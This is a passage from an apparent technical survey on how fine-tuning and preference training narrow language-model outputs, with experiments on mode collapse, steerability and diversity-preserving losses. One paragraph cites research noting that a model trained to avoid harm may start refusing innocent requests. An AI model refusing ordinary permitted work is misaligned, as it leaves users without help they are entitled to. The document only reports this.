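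Stated distributions can still be useful if they describe people better than the model's own choices do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both with human data on nine tasks and found that the stated distributions tended to be more accurate.

### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a target distribution and asked for one draw from it, repeating the request 200 times at temperature 1. When the target gave equal chances to the numbers 1 to 5, the model chose the same number 94.3% of the time. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it always chose A. Swapping the percentages made it switch to B, so it was responding to the instruction and not just defaulting to one letter.

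The logit gap between the top two answers ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, depending on the target. A 70/30 split needs a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 16.5, but the service allowed a maximum of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of the top answer.

Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. Across five target distributions, prompting for one draw at a time gave an average error of 0.52. Other prompts for single draws, including prompts for step-by-step reasoning, gave errors of 0.43 to 0.52. When the model wrote out the probabilities or a list of example draws, the error was 0.03.

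That success was partly copying, because the prompt stated the target. A test on 100 survey questions was harder, since the model had to estimate Americans' answers itself. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe many imaginary respondents and ask the model to answer as each one. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers reduced the error to 0.22. On the 25 questions where that distribution was least accurate, its error was 0.34, still lower than the simulated respondents' 0.49.

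When Jang and colleagues repeated some of the survey prompts 50 times, 57% of the respondent-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Each description gave only six traits, such as age, income and party, and people who share those traits often disagree with each other, even though any one of them might well answer that consistently.

Varying the prompt recovered some of the missing variation. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spacing, punctuation and a prefix had almost no effect. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the new variation was not just noise.

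In OLMo-2, the average error in single draws rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore worsened a weakness the base model already had. In three other model families, the average error was about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned Mistral model had gone through SFT without RLHF, so RLHF is not necessary for the effect.

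### Asking for a view that training opposed

Asking directly for a missing output works only if the model can still follow the request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models to favor one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions covered six cultural-value dimensions, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group, or planning versus flexibility. One question was whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

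They trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, for 12 training runs per setup. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those on work and family. The tests measured how often a model chose the trained side by default, whether it followed an instruction to take either side, and whether it could recognize which answer matched a described principle. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model succeeded for both sides.

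The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 with SFT. The default starts at 50% because the runs trained toward opposite sides.

| Stage | Trained side by default | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default shifted to the trained side early in the first pass over the data. Steerability also fell quickly, to 27% after 48 updates, out of at least 1,314 in a full run. The final results were almost the same on work and family questions, so the models had learned to favor a value and not just particular answers.

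DPO on GPT-4.1 mini shifted the default almost completely at every penalty strength tested, but steerability stayed above 80% with a stronger penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with a weaker one (β = 0.05). A model can therefore strongly favor one view by default and still give the other when asked.

RLHF on Llama-3.1 shifted the default further when the KL penalty, weighted by β, was weaker. The trained side's share was 52% at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. Disagreement in the preference data made little difference unless the labels were split nearly evenly. At β = 0.001, the trained side's share was 93% when the labels favored it on 75% of questions, and 70% when they favored it on 55%. The RLHF figures are less reliable than the SFT ones because most of the RLHF models put under 40% of their next-token probability on the two answer letters that the test compares.

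The loss of steerability was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A judge model scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. When told to take the side that SFT had trained against, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after. At one point late in training, it almost never chose that side's option in the multiple-choice test, but its written answers still leaned toward that side, scoring 4.89. The near-total loss in the table is therefore partly because the model became worse at picking the matching option, even when it could still argue for the view.

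### What recognition training restored

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify which answer fits it, or may identify the answer but still not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that in most steering failures, the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer. They then trained the one-sided Llama models to choose which of two answers matched a stated principle, using principles from both sides. After a few updates, steerability and recognition both rose above 90%, while the models' defaults mostly stayed where SFT had left them.

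This doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may carry over to the other. Before any training, Llama passed the steering test on 88% of questions and the recognition test on 76%, so on some questions it could follow the steering instructions without passing the recognition test.

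A second experiment, which trained models toward the majority views of opposing groups in Pew surveys, makes the link look weaker still. On political questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, although recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%. The extra training must therefore have taught the models something new or made the task clearer, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that the old ability had stayed intact.

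The recovery also had side effects. In one of the 12 runs on cultural values, the trained side's share of default answers fell to 35%. In another, only 21% of the written answers were still usable.

### Setting the mix of views during training

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's default replies, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. If κ is the strength of this penalty, training maximizes

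average reward − β × KL(model, reference) − κ × KL(views, target)

The best possible mix of views is then

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) × q(s)^a, with a = κ / (κ + β)

where p_RLHF(s) is the share that view s would have at the optimum of ordinary RLHF, and q(s) is its target share. The proof shows that only the shares of the views change. Within each view, the mix of replies is the same as under ordinary RLHF.

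In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred one answer, and ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 reduced the other to about one reply in a million. With a target of equal shares and κ = 1, the less popular answer gets about 22% of replies, and its share falls only to 20% as β approaches zero. If κ is 0.1 and β is still 0.1, it gets just 0.1%. The less popular answer keeps a substantial share only if the penalty for departing from the target is strong enough to offset the difference in reward.

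One judge model identifies prompts that involve the chosen value, and another places each reply on the seven-point scale. A running count tracks how common each position has been in recent replies. Replies get a bonus if their position is less common than the target and a penalty if it is more common. If a position should make up 25% of replies but makes up only 5%, the bonus is log(0.25/0.05), or about 1.6.

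In each of two runs, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another. The rewarded side's default share rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. For the value with a target, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The second run improved less, partly because many of its questions involved both values, so the reward worked against the target.

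The results are preliminary. The same judge model guided the training and scored the outcome. The method also matches the target across all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet the target while always giving one side on one question and the other side on another. A user who kept asking the same question would then see only one view. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

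### Which losses are shallow?

Losses are easiest to reverse when training has changed only the model's default output. The dialect result and the DPO runs with a strong penalty show that a model can stop producing a form by default and still produce it when asked, though this helps only users who know the form exists.

A lack of variety across repeated answers is harder to fix. Raising the temperature does little when the logit gaps are large, and suppressing Olmo 3's reasoning restored variety on few tasks. Asking for several answers at once recovers much more, so a good part of the loss occurs only when a prompt requests a single answer. Training can also increase variety. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from stated mathematical distributions. The models improved on types of distribution absent from the training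 data, and their open-ended random choices also became more varied.

The most severe loss in these experiments is that models fail to follow an explicit request after one-sided training. More prompting may not reverse this, but a short period of training on both sides can. Only people who can change the model's weights and have examples of the missing outputs can do that training. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided to trace its effects. Deployed models learn from a mixture of goals and values, and these experiments do not show how many of them have lost steerability this way.

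## What evidence speaks against the account?

Some studies suggest that post-training mostly removes poor answers, or that some models' outputs are too varied rather than too narrow. Others attribute the narrowing of outputs to something besides RLHF or fine-tuning. Some researchers think the narrowing may be desirable.

### Were the missing answers any good?

Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 with its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. They asked 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 broader ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They drew five answers to each question, had GPT-4 rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, and measured how many words the answers shared. They also tested the base model with three example answers in its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged.

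| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Word overlap between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 |
| Disputed | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 |
| Disputed | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 |
| Broad | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Broad | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| Broad | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 |

The examples alone produced about a third of the rise in overlap on disputed questions and more than half on broad ones, so some of the narrowing comes from answering like an assistant. Length probably adds to the overlap too, because the chat model's answers to disputed questions were eleven times as long as the base model's, and long answers on one subject share more words.

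GPT-4 also judged how much of each base answer's content appeared in the chat model's reply. When a base answer contained something the chat reply lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful. On disputed questions, the base model mostly argued for either yes or no, while the chat model tended to present both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model combines in a single reply the variety that the base model spreads across several.

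This works for questions, but a story can't combine five plots. A reply in Standard English can also contain everything a dialect reply says, so the method can't detect the loss of the dialect. It would also miss many rare forms, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. At that setting, the shop's chatbot would say "Howdy" about once in 1,300 replies. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the range of correct answers itself narrowed substantially on tasks with checkable answers.

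### More usable programs, but more duplicates

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good. They wrote 108 programming tasks that described the input but let the model decide what to compute, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any input.

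One study compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at several stages of training. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models on a measure of useful variety. The gain was 2.49 standard deviations for reinforcement learning, while the gain for DPO alone was not statistically significant. On 100 creative writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, the combined gain for DPO and reinforcement learning was 1.54 standard deviations.

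The gain in programming came from the preference-trained models producing more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the SFT models. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The SFT model produces 8 valid ones, all different, and the preference-trained model produces 24 valid ones, of which 12 are different. The user gets 12 different valid programs instead of 8, even though the share of valid programs that are different has fallen from 100% to 50%.

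The scoring also favors models with more valid programs. It averages over pairs of programs and counts a pair as different if only one of its programs is valid. A model that wrote 16 copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52, while a model that wrote 8 different valid programs and 24 broken ones would score 0.44. The writing score avoids this flaw because a low-quality story lowers the score of every pair it belongs to.

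### Is RLHF worse than other training?

After janus's correction about text-davinci-002, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether RLHF played a special role in mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares three OpenAI models: code-davinci-002 (a base model), text-davinci-002 (SFT) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). Each of the five prompts led up to a random number. Three asked an assistant for the number, and two imitated a computer terminal about to print it.

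On the two prompts from janus's original post, the SFT model concentrated its probability on a few numbers, but the RLHF model didn't converge on 97. The base model did not consistently have the highest next-token entropy across the prompts. The post suggests that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while SFT usually has no such penalty.

The test was small, covering only five prompts and one family of models. A commenter also pointed out that next-token entropy would not reveal that a model's stories all end in a wedding party. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002. The post later acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

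Newer models show a clearer pattern on random numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models chose less uniformly than their base versions in all 15 usable pairs. When Jang and colleagues asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-trained models did worse than base models at games that require random choices. But instruction tuning often combines SFT with preference training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

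Direct comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning conflict on which narrows outputs more. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, *TMS* (2026) found that SFT sharply reduced the entropy of the final answers, while GRPO preserved much more of it. Some of that entropy may have come from wrong answers, since a model that always answered correctly would have none. In *DeReason* (2026), reinforcement learning from a base model cut entropy from about 2.0 to below 0.10, leaving the model narrower than one that had gone through SFT first. RLHF is therefore not the only cause of narrowing, but these results don't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause.

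### Models that are too varied

Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's range of answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small instruction-tuned models on human survey answers, then measured the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model's answers are narrower than people's. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio came within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

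On programming problems, the models started on both sides of 1 and all moved closer to it:

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Readable programs before | Readable programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |

A program counted as "readable" if Python could parse it, whether or not it solved the problem. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

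Skobelev and colleagues also explain why the error can go either way. For a single token, the average ratio over many training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (V + B + A) / C

Here C is the human collision probability, V is the variance of the model's probabilities between runs, and B is the sum of its squared average errors. V and B can't be negative, so they can only add to narrowness. A is twice the sum, over all tokens, of the model's average error times the human probability. It is negative when the model moves probability from common human answers to uncommon ones, and it can outweigh V and B.

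Variance between training runs matters most when there is little data. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but half of the training runs produce a 60/40 model and the other half a 40/60 model. The average across runs is correct, but every run has a collision probability (the chance that two sampled answers match) of 0.52 instead of 0.50. In the experiments, small datasets raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey from 0.99 to 2.22, and larger datasets brought it back to 0.99.

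This is strong evidence that SFT has no fixed tendency to narrow, and it agrees with the update rule, which moves a form's probability towards its share of the data. The outcome therefore depends on whether the data contain enough human variety. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that SFT generalizes to solution methods that make up a large enough share of the training data, but this guarantee does not cover the rarest methods.

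A model can also underproduce a rare answer and still have a ratio near 1. If 98% of people give one answer and 2% another, a model that splits 99.5 to 0.5 gives the minority answer only a quarter as often as people do, yet its ratio is 1.03. After training on all the survey data, the models' median total variation distance from the human answers was between 0.06 and 0.11. That is a good match overall, but a model that close could still omit an answer that 2% of people give.

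The result covers SFT but not preference training. Skobelev and colleagues note that more data would not close the gap between the optimum of preference training and the human distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) also cites research in which fine-tuning brought models closer to human opinions but did not fully restore variety.

### Narrow paths in the base model

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a branching factor of 2 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

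The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that the text a model has already generated narrows the range of likely continuations, with or without post-training.

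Yang and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write answers in which the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. The researchers suggest that narrow continuations already exist in the base model, and that post-training mainly steers it into them with openings such as "Sure".

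But a continuation that the base model rarely produces has little effect on its usual output. Post-training can make that continuation the default. In the same study, post-training had a larger effect on the branching factor than model size, model generation or the detail in the prompt. It typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and sometimes reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Even halving it makes the effective number of 20-token texts about a million times smaller.

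On a story task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2-7B more than DPO did (42.3% versus 20.5%), but DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6% versus 14.9%).

Pretraining better explains some other shortages, such as the OLMo-2-7B base model's weak matching of stigmatized dialects.

### The effect of the chat template

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, with and without their templates. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding diversity on one story task doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain speaker labels, recovered less variety than removing them.

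The models' weights were the same with and without the template, so the narrowing depends partly on the prompt. To test the role of training, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with and without a template:

| Template used | Variety in stories | Variety in explanations | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and in use | 0.425 | 0.462 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
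| In training only | 0.551 | 0.524 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Never | 0.526 | 0.585 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

Removing the template only after training made the model worse at mathematics than its base model, which scored 26.2%, so some of its extra variety probably came from poor answers. The model that was never given a template kept much of the variety without this drop in mathematics. However, its variety increased little on two other story tasks, and its book recommendations became less varied.

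Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the template's repeated markers with a narrow way of replying. If so, the template triggers the narrowing, but the model learns that response during fine-tuning. Someone who runs an open model can remove the template, but most chatbot users cannot.

### When narrowing is useful

A model that rarely produces unlikely outputs is more reliable. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions, then loosened the sampling settings so that unlikely tokens came up more often. The base model Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its instruction-tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

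*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, makes a safety argument for narrowing a model's outputs. They want to use language models to predict what people would write, such as AI safety research. Pretraining makes a model give probability to everything people say, but does not fully prevent it from saying things that no person would. By contrast, if human approval measures how likely a person would be to say something, RLHF penalizes outputs that people would not produce, but does not ensure that the model produces everything they would.

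Suppose people give answers *a* and *b* equally often. One model gives each 45% of the time and nonsense 10% of the time, while another gives *a* 99% of the time and *b* 1%. Pretraining minimizes the forward KL divergence from people to the model, which is 0.11 for the first model and 1.61 for the second, so pretraining favors the first. The reverse KL is infinite for the first, because people never produce the nonsense, and 0.64 for the second. If a developer mainly wants to avoid outputs that people would never produce, the second model is safer, even though it has nearly lost *b*.

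But a model can avoid nonsense without losing *b*. If it gave each answer half the time, it would score zero on both measures. Hubinger and colleagues also see mode collapse as a possible sign that RLHF models differ from base models in other, more troubling ways. They note that a model trained to avoid harm may start refusing innocent requests. Their argument justifies making harmful or inhuman outputs rare, but not acceptable dialects or solutions.

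### Which claims the objections damage

The claim that tuning reduces rare forms more than quality requires is weakest for open-ended questions, where Lake and colleagues found little useful information missing. It is stronger for programs, where Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates among the valid ones. The argument that some narrowing is desirable limits the claim to acceptable outputs.

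The human-data experiments count against any general rule that fine-tuning makes rare forms less probable. They also weaken the claim that forms become less probable because they are rare, at least for SFT, where a form's share of the fine-tuning data matters more than its rarity. The branching-factor results are weaker evidence against the account, because they suggest how post-training narrows a model's default output.

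The template and human-data experiments both weaken the claim that losses are hard to undo. Removing a few template markers restored much of the variety, and so did training on a few thousand human answers. Neither experiment tracked whether particular rare forms came back. The random-number replication does not count against any of the four claims, because none of them depends on RLHF being worse than SFT.

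## Which changes to training keep rare outputs available, and at what cost?

Rare forms disappear for different reasons, which call for different fixes. If the example answers are too narrow, developers can collect them from broader sources. They can also change the loss that SFT minimizes, the pairs compared in preference training, or the reward used in reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these changes spread probability more widely than ordinary training does, and their drawbacks depend on which outputs receive the extra probability.

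### Taking less from unlikely tokens

In ordinary SFT, every token other than the one in the example loses some of its logit, in proportion to its probability. GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization, takes more of this from the likeliest tokens and less from the unlikely ones. Li and colleagues achieve this with a sharpened copy of the model's own probabilities. If p(j) is the model's probability for token j, then s(j) is what that probability would be at a temperature T below 1. For an example whose next token is y, the loss is

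L = −log p(y) + Σ_j s(j) log p(j)

where training treats the values of s as constants.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this amounts to cross-entropy at a different temperature. The first term has the usual gradient for logit j, which is p(j) − 1 for the example's token and p(j) for any other. The gradient of the second term is s(j) − p(j). Adding them cancels p(j) and leaves

∂L/∂z_j = s(j) − 1 if j is the token in the example, and s(j) otherwise

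The loss −T log s(y) has the same gradient as GEM, because differentiating log s(y) produces a factor of 1/T that cancels the T in front. GEM is therefore ordinary SFT on sharpened predictions, with the sharpening removed when people use the model.

Li and colleagues set T to 0.7. For the shop's chatbot, which says "Hello" 70% of the time and "Howdy" 2%, this gives sharpened probabilities of 82% and 0.5%. One step of size 1 on a "Hello" example then lowers the logit of "Howdy" by 0.005, compared with 0.02 under cross-entropy. "Howdy" loses 10% of its probability, compared with 18% under cross-entropy.

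The average update reaches zero when the sharpened probabilities match the data, so the unsharpened probabilities end up flatter than the data. If the four greetings make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the examples, exact training with T = 0.7 gives them 58%, 24%, 13% and 5%. "Howdy" becomes more than twice as common as in the data. A typing error in 0.1% of the examples would become about six times as common, and a greeting that never appears in the examples would still fall to zero. Ordinary SFT followed by sampling at a temperature of 1/0.7 has the same optimum. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops before reaching it, so the two approaches produce different models.

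In the main test by Li and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B, GEM raised the entropy of the model's outputs from 0.42 to 0.76. Given 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 82.5% of HumanEval programming problems, up from 75.5% with cross-entropy. Its direct answers were about as good as before (32.6% correct versus 32.7%). GEM also caused less forgetting, with the average score on six general tests falling by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 points under cross-entropy. GEM needs almost no extra memory or computing time.

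### Giving rare examples more weight

Klypa and Cherednichenko treat GEM as a remedy for forgetting what pretraining taught. Against "ignorance" of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, they use focal loss, which computer-vision researchers designed for datasets where some categories have few examples:

L = −(1 − p(y))^γ log p(y)

This multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

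With γ = 3, a token that the model gives a 2% probability has a weight of 1.17, and one at 70% has a weight of 0.09. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore have little effect on training.

Their own loss, tempered focal or TOFU, applies this weight to GEM's update:

L = −g(p(y)) × T log s(y)

The weight uses the unsharpened probability because sharpening would make small probabilities smaller and give the rarest tokens too much influence. The table shows results for OLMo-2-13B, a base model fine-tuned on a public set of instructions. Overlap is Self-BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words and phrases the answers to one prompt share. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5.

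| Training | Story overlap | Story quality | Short-prompt overlap | Short-prompt quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU brought the variety of the stories back to the base model's level with a small drop in quality. It also gave the most varied answers on a benchmark that measures differences in meaning. The last row, for a training loss that Verine and colleagues designed, shows that a diversity score can improve while the text gets much worse.

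The evidence from mathematics is harder to interpret. With 16 attempts per problem, TOFU raised the share of GSM8K problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average accuracy of an attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the cross-entropy model at a temperature of 1 but the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, because those two models' results were too unstable at 1. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the temperature.

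TOFU did not lower factual accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. However, both tests used only the model's most likely answer, so they didn't measure whether a more varied model states more falsehoods when its answers are sampled. TOFU also did not make Qwen-3 or Phi-4, the two models with built-in safeguards, comply with more harmful requests. The other models already complied so often that the test could hardly have detected an increase.

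The gains in variety from GEM and focal loss, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take as support for their diagnosis of forgetting and ignorance, should appear even in a model with neither problem. Both losses flatten any mixture of answers, regardless of what narrowed it. Suppose 80% of the training examples use one form and 20% use another. Setting the average gradient to zero gives an 80/20 split for cross-entropy, about 73/27 for GEM with T = 0.7, and about 59/41 for focal loss and TOFU with the settings Klypa and Cherednichenko chose.

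### Leaving predictable tokens alone

Some tokens have only one acceptable value, such as the result of a sum, and extra variety there just adds mistakes. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, encourage variety only where the model seems to have a choice. At each position they add up the probabilities of the model's two likeliest tokens. Where the total is high, they use ordinary cross-entropy. At roughly the 30% of positions where it is lowest, the loss becomes

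L = −log p(y) + (p(y) − 1/2)²

They describe the second term as pushing the example token's probability, p, towards 0.5. At the strength they use, this term never outweighs the first. The combined loss multiplies the ordinary update by (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.28 when p is 0.9. The model still grows more confident in the example's token, but more slowly.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with several losses, aiming to leave more for reinforcement learning to explore. They then trained each version with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over eight mathematics tests. DFT is a loss that weights each token by the model's confidence in it.

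| Loss in SFT | Overlap after SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0% | 37.7% |

DFT did best before reinforcement learning and worst after it, which fits the idea that GRPO needs varied answers. GEM's result doesn't fit so well, since its answers were more varied than those from cross-entropy but it still did worse after GRPO. Yijie Chen and colleagues attribute this to GEM encouraging variety at every token. When they removed the selection step from SED-SFT, accuracy after GRPO dropped to 35.1%, slightly below cross-entropy.

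The gain depends on the settings. When SED-SFT encouraged variety at 80% of positions, the model scored lower than one trained with cross-entropy, and at 50% or 20% the two scored about the same. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct the gain was 1.2 points. The selection step also relies on the model's own confidence. If earlier training has already pushed "Hello" to 99%, the greeting will seem to have no alternatives, and SED-SFT will not make "Howdy" more likely.

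### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues, who split the KL penalty into an entropy term and a reference term, give each term its own weight in a method they call soft preference learning. If w is the weight on entropy and β the weight on closeness to the reference, the optimum becomes

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/w) × exp( r(y)/w )

The DPO version needs no reward model. It minimizes

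L = −log σ( w log[ p(y⁺) / p(y⁻) ] − β log[ p_ref(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁻) ] )

which is ordinary DPO when w equals β. Take the earlier case in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. With β = 0.1, the other answer appears about once in a million replies if w is also 0.1, once in a thousand if w is 0.2, and 6% of the time if w is 0.5. At w = 1 it gets its full 20%.

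Raising w acts like raising the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. At w = 0.2, the 35-to-1 odds of "Hello" over "Howdy" shrink to about 6 to 1 if raters like them equally. The ranking of answers doesn't change, so a bad answer that was more likely than a good one stays more likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with standard DPO and with soft preference learning, and gave it 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, soft preference learning beat standard DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Raising DPO's sampling temperature narrowed the gap to 4%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, as expected when the most likely answer is usually right. In chat, quality fell as w rose, but the replies never became mostly nonsense, whereas at high temperatures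 they did. They found that soft preference learning worked best at settings between standard DPO and full matching of the raters.

### When preference matching leaves out the rarest answers

Xiao and colleagues had to keep the reference model in some form, because full preference matching produced nonsense. Their practical version sets a threshold on the reference probability. Answers above it get the entropy term, and answers below it get the ordinary KL penalty. With both weights at 1, the optimum is

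p*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)) above the threshold, and p_ref(y) exp(r(y)) below it

This method matches raters' preferences among answers that the reference model already finds likely, but it can make the rarest answers rarer. Suppose raters like all four greetings equally and the threshold is 10%. "Hello" and "Hi" each get a weight of 1, while "Hey" and "Howdy" keep weights of 0.08 and 0.02. After rescaling, "Hello" and "Hi" each have about 48%, and "Howdy" falls to about 1%, whereas ordinary RLHF would have left it at 2%.

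In their experiment with Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies and compared how the language model and the reward model divided probability within each pair. With a threshold of 0.3, the two agreed more closely than under ordinary RLHF, with average KL divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57. But the language model's output became less varied. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which they attribute to the model concentrating on answers above the threshold. Perplexity also rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254.

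### Choosing the rarest good answer

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change the preference pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It uses the rarest high-scoring answer as the chosen one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one, whereas standard practice uses the best and the worst. The parameter ρ sets how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as high-scoring. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, how uncommon its words are, or a judge model's assessment.

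Rejecting common answers instead of improbable ones should also reduce the squeezing effect. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

When asked to invent characters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of them Astrid. After standard DPO on fresh samples, 11.6% of first names in 10,000 outputs were distinct. After training with the new preference pairs, 52.0% were distinct, and the two sets of outputs had similar reward-model scores. All valid characters had the same score in this task, so training favored some names over others only because they were rarer. The count doesn't show whether real people have those names, and other attempts to reduce repeated names have led models to make up new ones.

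In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, its lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than those of a DPO model, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model expanded each list into a one-paragraph story, the stories had only 15% more distinct words than those written from the DPO model's lists.

### Paying more for rare correct answers

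In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can make up for an answer's rarity. GX-Chen and colleagues work backwards from the optimum of KL-regularized training. A common good answer a and a rare good answer b end up equally likely if

r(b) = r(a) + β log[ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ]

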